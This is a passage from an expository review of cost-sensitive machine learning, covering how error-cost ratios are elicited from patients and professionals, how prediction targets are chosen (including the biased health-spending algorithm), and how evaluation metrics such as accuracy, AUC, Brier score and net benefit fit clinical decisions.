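*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first user test, with ten people. All ten thought missing cancers was worse than raising false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The method inferred ratios ranging from about 1.8 to 31. To check them, the researchers asked each person to choose one classifier from each of 15 random pairs. For nine of the ten people, the inferred ratio predicted at least 13 of the 15 choices.

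This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers had no simpler method to compare with, and some random pairs may have been easy for anyone who wants to avoid missing cancers. The search was also coarse at low thresholds. For the two most cautious participants, it narrowed the threshold only to between about 1.6% and 4.7%, which covers ratios from 20 to 63.

Few of the participants had any healthcare knowledge, and they said a description of how the errors would affect patients would have helped. A table of misses and false alarms can bring out people's priorities, but it doesn't show what happens after a missed cancer. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) extends the method to costs and rewards other than accuracy, which would give people more to consider.

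Hiranandani and colleagues proved that their search tolerates some noise in the answers. But *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that methods that choose each question based on earlier answers often assume people's preferences are stable and follow a known type of formula. If a doctor's priorities shift during the session, an early answer may rule out the threshold the doctor would later prefer.

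Developers can also avoid asking about costs. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives a cost for each example from how closely its labellers agreed. If nine say yes and one says no, the cost of getting it wrong is log(10/2), or about 1.6. If they split five to five, it is zero. This measures how clear a case is, which can differ greatly from how much harm an error would do. If labellers split evenly over a possible tumour, for example, the cost is zero, even though an error could do serious harm.

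### Patients, professionals and groups

The choice of whom to ask can change the answer as much as the choice of method. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked patients and healthcare professionals to choose between two versions of a scan for bowel cancer. One version would find one more cancer per 5,000 people screened but raise more false alarms. The median patient would accept 4,250 extra false alarms, the highest number offered, to find that one cancer, while the median healthcare professional would accept 1,250.

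Each false alarm would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that about one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At the patients' median, there would therefore be eight or nine perforations for each additional cancer found. The professionals may have better understood what that means, but the patients were closer in age and circumstances to the people who would have the scan. All the choices were hypothetical, and as *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* warns about a similar survey of Australian women, such choices may not reflect people's true preferences.

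Bringing people together lets them question each other's reasons. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tested a method in which a group discusses and weighs the harms. Some participants argued strongly for avoiding deaths even when a death was very unlikely compared with the other harms. A facilitator who had the probabilities could correct this. The group's thresholds were also systematically higher than those from written patient cases, which may just reproduce existing guidelines.

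If the group still disagrees, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose five people give ratios of 3, 9, 10, 20 and 99. The mean is about 28 and the median is 10. If the last person exaggerates and says 999, the mean jumps to about 208, but the median stays at 10. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) studies the related problem of combining reviewers' opinions about what makes a good scientific paper. It proves that, within a broad family of losses, only the sum of absolute differences meets three conditions: it respects unanimous opinions, ranks a paper at least as high as one with clearly worse recommendations, and gives reviewers no reason to exaggerate. In the simplified setting of the proof, minimizing this loss gives the median.

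A median protects against exaggeration but gives no extra weight to those who would suffer the harm. If the person who said 99 is the only patient in the group, the patient's view has hardly any effect.

### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some people object to trading one harm against another at any ratio. In the bowel cancer study, a quarter of the participants refused to give up the extra cancer detection even at the highest number of false alarms offered. Some of them had not considered the harm of false alarms. Of the 47 people who refused at first, 16 changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed this harm, and the other 31 still refused.

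People who decline to name a ratio still choose one implicitly when they act on a predicted risk, though. Vickers and colleagues point out that using a predicted risk to make a decision requires a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio. A hospital that refuses to compare a missed cancer with an unnecessary biopsy still makes that comparison when it decides which patients to send for a biopsy.

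Developers can instead set a limit on one harm and minimise the other costs within that limit. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest capping the risk of harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. If a lender wrongly refuses loans to 8% of other applicants, it could wrongly refuse at most 10% of the protected group. This prevents the lender from accepting a lot of unfairness for a little more accuracy. But somebody still has to choose the ratio, and a lender could meet the limit by wrongly refusing more of the other applicants.

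### Using a range of costs

A single ratio can also hide disagreement. Vickers and colleagues expect thresholds to differ between patients. A man with young children may want to find any dangerous cancer early, while an older man may care more about avoiding an invasive procedure. They therefore recommend using a measure called net benefit to compare models over a range of reasonable thresholds.

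A range of reasonable thresholds can settle some decisions even when people disagree about the exact threshold. If reasonable thresholds for a biopsy run from 5% to 20%, everyone should agree to do a biopsy at a risk of 30% and not to do one at 2%. Only patients whose risk falls between 5% and 20% need a discussion.

But experts may disagree about the range. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, while *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* evaluates a newer prostate cancer model at thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%. Compared with a standard rule, the model avoided 31 biopsies at the 20% threshold, 44 at 25% and 65 at 30%. It missed no additional significant cancers at the first two thresholds, but missed six at 30%. Figures like these help a doctor and patient compare thresholds even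 if they can't state a ratio.

### Passing cases to a person

A system can also abstain and refer a difficult case to a person, as in the credit task with a human reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines this option with unequal error costs. Developers must also assign a cost to each referral, because a specialist's time is limited. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 9 and the specialist is always right, the system should never refer a case when a referral costs more than 0.9.

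Such a rule depends on the model's probabilities, which may be least reliable for unusual cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data contained nobody similar. Because a model could be very confident about such a person without good reason, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a human. This works only if the human has time to respond. A machine that has to react in milliseconds may have no safe option except to stop.

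Russell, who criticised equal error costs in the Google Photos case, proposes a more general remedy in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from what people say and do. One of his examples is recommending medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers are not known at the start.

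Russell models this as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a robot's task is to achieve an objective that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible objectives and updates them as the human acts, makes requests or gives orders. The robot generally has a reason to let the human switch it off, because the attempt is evidence about what the human wants.

Uncertainty about costs matters only if the machine can learn more. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, and a missed case is equally likely to cost 9 or 99, depending on the patient's priorities. A system that can't ask about those priorities should use the average, 54, and act at any risk above about 1.8%. For a patient at 5% risk, it would act, at an expected cost of 0.95. If it could ask, it would still act when a missed case costs 99, but it would do nothing when a missed case costs 9, at an expected cost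 of 0.45. The average expected cost would fall to 0.70, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.25. For a patient at 20% risk, acting is right whether a missed case costs 9 or 99, so asking would gain nothing.

Russell acknowledges several unsolved problems, and the studies of doctors and patients show that these problems already matter for simple decisions. People's actions don't always reflect their preferences. A machine that assumed they did might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose, and one that learned from hospital records could copy doctors' mistakes about how well a drug works. Preferences also change over time, and a machine might influence people to want things that are easier to provide. When a decision affects several people, someone must decide whose preferences the machine should follow. A loan system that followed the lender's preferences would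 make different decisions from one that followed the applicant's.

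## How do teams choose what a model predicts?

Weighting errors correctly helps only if the labels measure what people care about. The target variable is as much a part of the training objective as the loss function. Suppose a hospital puts a heavy weight on missed pneumonias but trains on labels like those of ChestX-ray14, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. The model then learns to avoid missing X-rays whose reports the software would flag for pneumonia, whether or not the patients have it.

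Changing the loss function can't correct a wrong target. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups are ill, but doctors diagnose 80% of the ill patients in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The records then list 40% of group A and 20% of group B as ill, but they would be the same if those were the true rates of illness and doctors diagnosed every case. Any loss is calculated from the records, so it has the same value in both situations, and training produces the same model. If doctors are missing cases, that model wrongly predicts that group B is half as likely to be ill as group A. Correcting this error requires information about how doctors diagnose, which the records don't contain.

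*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) points out that testing often fails to reveal the problem too, because developers usually label the test data the same way as the training data. If a model predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime, its test score measures how well it predicts arrests. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute blames the persistence of such errors largely on a narrow idea of accuracy, in which a prediction is accurate if it matches the label.

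### From good leads to credit scores

Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for turning a broad goal into a prediction task. Passi and Barocas studied it at a large US e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. Their paper follows a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor or limited credit histories. CarCorp sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

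The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as whether the dealer could give the person a loan. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

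CarCorp didn't have the data for this. It processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but dealers had little incentive to report whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, the teams looked for something they could predict with existing data. Credit scores seemed promising because they strongly affect approval. US law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. The team hoped to predict the scores of the rest.

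These ranges came from different companies and overlapped. One company might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The business analysts then suggested predicting only whether a score was above 500, because market research and word of mouth indicated that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. But many people were in the 476–525 range, which contains scores on both sides of 500. A data scientist tried many ways of separating them, and the accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

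The target changed from a good lead to a likely loan, then to a particular dealer's decision, and finally to a credit score above 500. Each change made the task easier to fit to the available data, and none involved the loss function. By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart, although the company had set out to find good leads.

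The choice of target also affected who might get a loan. With matching, CarCorp could send someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had approved similar people, but under the 500 rule it wouldn't send that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have learned from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudices behind them. The 500 rule might also have introduced dealers to people they would otherwise have overlooked. The staff never explicitly debated these effects. Business needs, cost and the available data shaped the target much more than anyone's ethical views did.

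A single abandoned project can't show how often this happens. The researchers chose it because the changes were particularly easy to see, though they report similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects.

### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found the same kind of improvisation elsewhere. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for building things from whatever materials are at hand. The researchers interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. They also gave each one an invented task, such as choosing an outcome to identify students who were academically at risk.

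The data scientists balanced five criteria:

| Criterion | What the team asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target measure the concept we care about? | A long stay in an emergency department may reflect staffing levels and not illness |
| Predictability | Can a model predict it well enough? | One data scientist required an AUC of at least 0.7 to continue a project |
| Simplicity | Can we explain and maintain it? | An essay-scoring team rejected a model with several targets because the code was less reliable |
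| Portability | Will it work at other sites? | A veterinary team used coarse health information so that its model would work in different clinics |
| Resource requirements | Can we afford the data and the upkeep? | A maths-tutoring team avoided extra tests because they would take up pupils' school time |

The teams were often more flexible about validity than about predictability. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because a team can express predictability as a single number with a pass mark, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

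When a target failed one of these criteria, the data scientists could change it in several ways. One data scientist wanted to predict the complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which turned out to be hard to predict from the available measurements. The data scientist switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to those measurements. Some of the inputs were so close to the definition of the new target that good predictions might have meant very little. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have been stricter about a model meant for a clinic.

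Other teams combined several outcomes into one target. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, a data scientist predicted their school grades from their standardised test scores. Students whose grades were lower than predicted got a low work-ethic score. The data scientist, who also taught first-year students, noticed that those with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework. The work-ethic scores also matched later dropout and graduation fairly well. But a student might also get lower grades than predicted because of illness, a part-time job or strict grading at their school. Those students might well drop out more often too, so the match with dropout doesn't show that the score measures work ethic.

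Combined targets can also be hard to defend within a company. Another data scientist built a measure of student engagement from several outcomes, but engineers and product managers distrusted it when it suggested that their new features hadn't worked. A single outcome that they considered "hard data" was easier to justify, so the data scientist used that, even though the combined measure was more valid in some ways.

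When a good measure is scarce, a team can predict it from more widely available data. Guerdan and colleagues call this strategy bridging. An online learning company wanted to know whether changes to its lessons helped weak readers, but it had reading-test scores from only a small fraction of schools. Its data scientists trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils did in an early lesson, and checked the estimates against the test scores they had.

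Teams also refined definitions gradually. The veterinary data scientist worked with vets to define animal diseases, looking for animals that the current definition misclassified and adding rules to fix the errors. This took 20 to 30 rounds. The data scientist was satisfied once the definition covered the main features of a disease, even if it mislabelled 10% of cases.

Some teams began by copying choices from earlier projects. The essay-scoring team adopted the most prominent performance measure in its field, and the resulting model almost never gave the top score of six. Some students submitted an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a six, and the team switched to a measure that gave them some chance of getting one.

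A data scientist trained a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the model was meant for everyone attending a general clinic. No strategy worked in this case, and the data scientist ended the project, learning only later of a biostatistics method that suited the problem.

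### Should teams improvise their targets?

Improvisation can lead to invalid targets. In several projects, the interviewees lowered their standards for validity to get better predictions or a simpler model, which Guerdan and colleagues call standard erosion. A team that keeps swapping targets until it finds a predictable one may end up with a target of little use.

The usual advice in the social sciences is to define the concept, design a way to measure it and only then collect data. Guerdan and colleagues object that this assumes time and money that most teams don't have. One interviewee said, "you can't create data that don't exist." Some researchers have proposed that teams define the whole prediction task before training any model, but the essay-scoring team found its problem only by seeing what its model did.

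This is a good argument against demanding ideal data from every team, but a weaker one for accepting any particular target, because an invalid target is still invalid when a team uses it for lack of money. The coeliac project shows that a team can also stop. Guerdan and colleagues propose a compromise in which teams can still change the target but set a minimum standard for each criterion before they begin.

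Their study relies on the data scientists' own accounts, so it can't show how well the improvised targets worked. The researchers recruited participants from their professional networks and required them to have training or experience in education or healthcare. Teams without that knowledge may choose worse targets.

### Medical spending as a stand-in for health

One of the best-documented cases of a badly chosen target comes from US healthcare. Many health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose who receives it. By industry estimates, organisations apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied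 a widely used one with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

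There were some sensible reasons to predict cost. One aim of the programme was to save money, sicker patients tend to cost more, and insurers already have the cost data. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

By that standard, the algorithm treated both groups about equally. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, the following year's care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

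The difference arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to have the same predicted cost. More accurate cost predictions would have reproduced this gap, so a better loss function on the same target would not have helped.

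Changing the target did help. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and tested them on patients they had held back. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
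| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions and about a quarter less of the total costs. The two models were almost equally good at finding patients with avoidable costs, which the programme is mainly meant to prevent.

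According to the paper's abstract, remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from changing the target. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. None of the three new models came close to 46.5%.

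Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been chosen at random from groups with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same groups would have raised it to 26.9%.

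The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

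The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could underestimate need in the same groups as spending does. Neither target measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but checking this would require comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without the extra help.

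In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the case to show that extra information can do harm when a model predicts the wrong target. They trained two models to predict future spending, one on all the available information and one on current health alone. For every programme size they tested, the model trained on current health alone found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients for the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but among equally ill patients it may mostly reflect who has better access to care.

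This result comes from a synthetic version of the original study's data, which the researchers had released to protect patients' privacy, so it is not an independent replication. Leaving out inputs is also not a general remedy, because a team needs some idea of how the inputs relate to the true outcome to know which ones to drop.

Length of hospital stay is another health target that, like spending, can cause this type of problem. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay, so that case managers could help those with short expected stays leave sooner. The algorithm learned that patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, which would have directed help away from them. The developers abandoned it before anyone used it. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that they found biased algorithms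 throughout the health system while working with dozens of organisations, though organisations that already suspected a problem may have been more likely to work with them.

### Testing a target before training

The flaw in the spending target could be found without any algorithm, by comparing what the health system spent on Black and White patients with the same number of illnesses. A team can check any candidate target this way if it has a better measure of what it cares about. If that measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group. The team can also rank past cases by each candidate target and check whether different people rank highest.

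A team should also ask what else could affect the recorded outcome. People who know the workplace can often answer this. One data scientist, for example, pointed out that crowding can lengthen a stay in an emergency department. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the related question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also helps to ask how people came to have a recorded outcome. In the coeliac project, asking this at the start would have revealed that only patients who looked ill had test results.

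One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees ran a quick check by comparing how common a disease was in the diagnostic codes with how common it should have been, and took a large mismatch as a warning. Others reviewed individual cases with experts. The essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers why each had received its score.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, describe a more technical test that needs only a small sample. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, and estimate how many examples it would need to learn about each group. A large difference between the estimates suggests that the target selects different kinds of people in each group. On 1,024 patients from the health-spending data, the estimates for high-cost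 Black and White patients differed by about 39%. The estimates did not differ significantly when the researchers used chronic conditions as the target.

The test therefore favoured the better target, but in this case the researchers already knew which target was better. It could also miss a target that is equally wrong for every group. For example, if hospital spending depended mainly on how close people lived to a hospital, the estimates might be the same for Black and White patients even though spending was a poor measure of anyone's health.

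Sometimes nobody can measure the true outcome, as with crimes that the police never hear about. In such cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the outcome under a range of plausible assumptions. They tried this with 25,918 felony arrests, using models that predicted future arrests. Adding information about how heavily the police patrolled an area made predictions of simulated crime worse under some assumptions and better under others. A team can use such a simulation to check whether its decision depends on which assumption is true, but not to find out which one is.

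These tests are most useful if the team decides in advance what result would rule a target out. Otherwise, the team may excuse a bad result once it has a model that predicts the target well. For instance, a hospital could decide to reject any measure of need that differs by more than 10% between equally ill groups. Medical spending would have failed this test, because the $1,801 gap was more than a fifth of either group's average yearly cost per patient.

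## Do the measures used to compare models fit their use?

A team with a sound target still needs an evaluation metric to choose among candidate models. Unlike a training loss, a metric doesn't need a gradient, so the team can use the error rate, the number of missed cases or an estimate of total harm. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should choose a metric to suit the practical problem, not just because it matches their loss, and that the metric can then guide the choice of loss.

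### Four ways to score one model

The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help doctors choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare 32 measures on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly cleared the other 296.

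Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right, here 710 out of 894, or 79%. It counts the 20 missed cancers and the 164 false alarms as 184 equal errors.

ADNEX had an AUC (also written AUC-ROC) of 0.91. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it requires no threshold, but it also doesn't show whether the probabilities are correct. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged but put even women at extremely high risk below the threshold.

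The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities and, like cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule. It is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common the disease is. Flores and colleagues suggest comparing it with the score of a forecast that gives every patient the same probability. If 20% of patients are ill, a forecast of 0.2 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.16. A model with a score of 0.10 improves on that by 37.5%.

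Net benefit puts the good and bad results of a decision on one scale. For n patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. ADNEX has a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or about 0.443. Vickers and colleagues explain that net benefit is measured in true positives, so this result is equivalent to finding about 44 cancers per 100 women with no false positives.

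The model's net benefit is useful when compared with that of treating every woman the same way. Giving all the women advanced surgery has a net benefit of about 0.428, and giving it to none of them has a net benefit of zero. The model's advantage of 0.014 over advanced surgery for all is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any cancers. The improvement looks much larger when measured by accuracy, which is 79% for the model and 49% for advanced surgery for all.

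Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for ADNEX, and using the model was better than both alternatives throughout that range.

### The more accurate classifier can do more harm

Accuracy is a special case of net benefit in which both errors cost the same. At a threshold of 50%, t/(1 − t) is 1, so net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by n. The number of true negatives is the number of healthy patients minus the number of false positives. Therefore

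accuracy = net benefit at t = 0.5 + share of patients who are healthy

The share of healthy patients is the same for every classifier, so the two measures always put classifiers in the same order.

The order can change when the costs differ. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm:

| | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% |
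|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 50 | 50 | 30 | 92% | 0.047 |
| Classifier B | 90 | 10 | 200 | 79% | 0.068 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 0 |

Classifier A is more accurate than classifier B, but its errors do more harm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 9, the total harm is 480 for A and 290 for B. B is the better choice whenever a missed case is more than 4.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating nobody is also more accurate than using B, although it finds no cases.

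A model can even score higher on accuracy by reporting the wrong probability. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of disease and the clinic treats anyone above 10%. A correct forecast leads to treatment, which has a 20% chance of being scored as right. A false forecast of 5% leads to no treatment, which has an 80% chance of being scored as right. Van Calster and colleagues saw this effect with ADNEX, which had underestimated the risk in these women, 23% more of whom had cancer than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the Brier score improved, but accuracy and F1 got worse.

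Some of the difference between two classifiers may come from their thresholds. If classifier A outputs probabilities, a lower threshold might let it find as many cases as B. Net benefit always uses the threshold implied by the costs of each type of error, so it penalises a model whose probabilities are wrong. Expected cost instead uses whichever threshold makes the total cost of errors lowest. With a cost of 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm, ADNEX's expected cost per woman is 0.385 at the implied threshold of 10% but 0.35 at 6%. Net benefit is therefore more suitable if doctors will use the probabilities as they are, and expected cost if the hospital will first adjust the threshold on its own patients.

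### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a metric based on whether users can decide each case separately or have a fixed number of places to fill, and whether the team knows the threshold or the number of places when it chooses the model.

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number of places uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC-ROC, AUC-PR |
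| Threshold or number of places known | Net benefit (accuracy if both errors cost the same) | Precision or recall among the selected cases |

Precision is the share of selected cases that are true cases, and recall is the share of all true cases that the model selects. AUC-PR summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds.

If the team knows how many cases can be acted on, it can compare models without deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose a hospital has ten intensive-care beds. If one model's top ten contains seven patients who need a bed and another's contains six, the first model has both more true positives and fewer false positives, so it is better however serious each kind of error is. This doesn't work if some cases matter more than others, as large payments do in fraud detection.

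AUC is less suitable for decisions about individual cases. Flores and colleagues describe how the statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that a calibrated model's AUC reflects its average regret when its own predictions are used as the thresholds. If a model gives most patients a risk of 2% to 5%, its AUC depends mostly on thresholds in that range, even if no doctor would use them. Two models' AUCs can therefore reflect different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms.

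Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless consider AUC essential to report, together with net benefit, a calibration plot and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. AUC can help developers identify what is wrong with a model. Recalibration can correct probabilities that are too high or too low, but it usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so a low AUC suggests that the model needs better information or training. The researchers agree that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. For example, *Decision curve analysis* mentions a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated. AUC alone can't show which model would lead to better decisions about biopsies.

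### A score for plausible costs only

A team often knows a range of reasonable thresholds but not the exact one. The ordinary Brier score averages over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that this range includes thresholds no clinician would use, and Flores and colleagues responded with a version of the score that averages only over a chosen range.

To calculate it, the team moves any prediction outside the range to the nearest end and computes the squared error. It then subtracts the squared error that a perfect prediction would have after the same adjustment. With a range of 5% to 20%, three patients would have these scores:

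| Patient | Prediction | Adjusted prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 2% | 5% | 0.95² − 0.80² = 0.2625 |
| Ill | 50% | 20% | 0.80² − 0.80² = 0 |
| Healthy | 50% | 20% | 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375 |

Everyone whose threshold is within the range would already treat the second patient at a prediction of 50%, so raising it to 90% would not change the score. The missed case has a score seven times as high as the false alarm. This matches how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm for a user whose threshold is 12.5%, the middle of the range. Averaged over all patients, the score is proportional to the average regret of users in the range.

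In a breast cancer study, a different model scored best on each of three metrics. Logistic regression had the highest AUC, the ordinary XGBoost model had the lowest log loss, and the XGBoost model modified to focus on a 2% threshold had the best restricted Brier score.

This version of the score gives every threshold in the range equal weight, which is also an assumption. A team can first compare the models' decision curves. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout the range, the weights do not affect the choice.

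### Which metrics do researchers report?

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for the metrics researchers use for two-class classifiers. The conferences were ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health). Among papers with such classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score each appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

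The survey is good evidence that accuracy and AUC are common, but weaker evidence of how rare the alternatives are. The researchers checked only a few papers by hand. They instructed the language model to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but left both off the list of metric names it could use in its summary. The list did include mean squared error, which is the same as the Brier score for two-class probabilities, so the language model may have recorded some papers' Brier scores under that name.

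Human readers found a similar pattern in medical imaging papers. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), by Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, examined 126 classification papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a society for medical image computing. Accuracy appeared in 72.4% of papers and AUC in 54.5%, but only 3.3% reported expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The study's list of reported metrics includes neither net benefit nor expected cost.

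Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers on language and computer vision, published between 2017 and 2021, for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 used accuracy or the error rate, and 74 used F-scores or measures of overlap between predicted and true regions. Most of the common metrics, including accuracy and F1, could not distinguish between types of error. Common measures of error in numerical predictions also give the same score to a forecast that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount.

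### Comparing methods and choosing models for use

Researchers have good reason to use standard metrics when comparing learning methods. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between learner-centric evaluation, which measures how well a method learns, and application-centric evaluation, which predicts what will happen when people use a particular model. A researcher who invents a new kind of network may have no application in mind, and therefore no basis for treating some errors as more serious than others. Accuracy on a shared set of images then gives a simple comparison with earlier methods.

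This defence probably covers many of the ICML papers in the survey by Flores and colleagues. They argue that researchers' metrics often don't match the decisions their models would support, but a paper that only compares learning methods may not concern any particular decision. The output of their second language model suggested that most of the decisions were about separate cases, but they left this result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. Using accuracy is harder to defend in a paper that recommends a model for a clinic.

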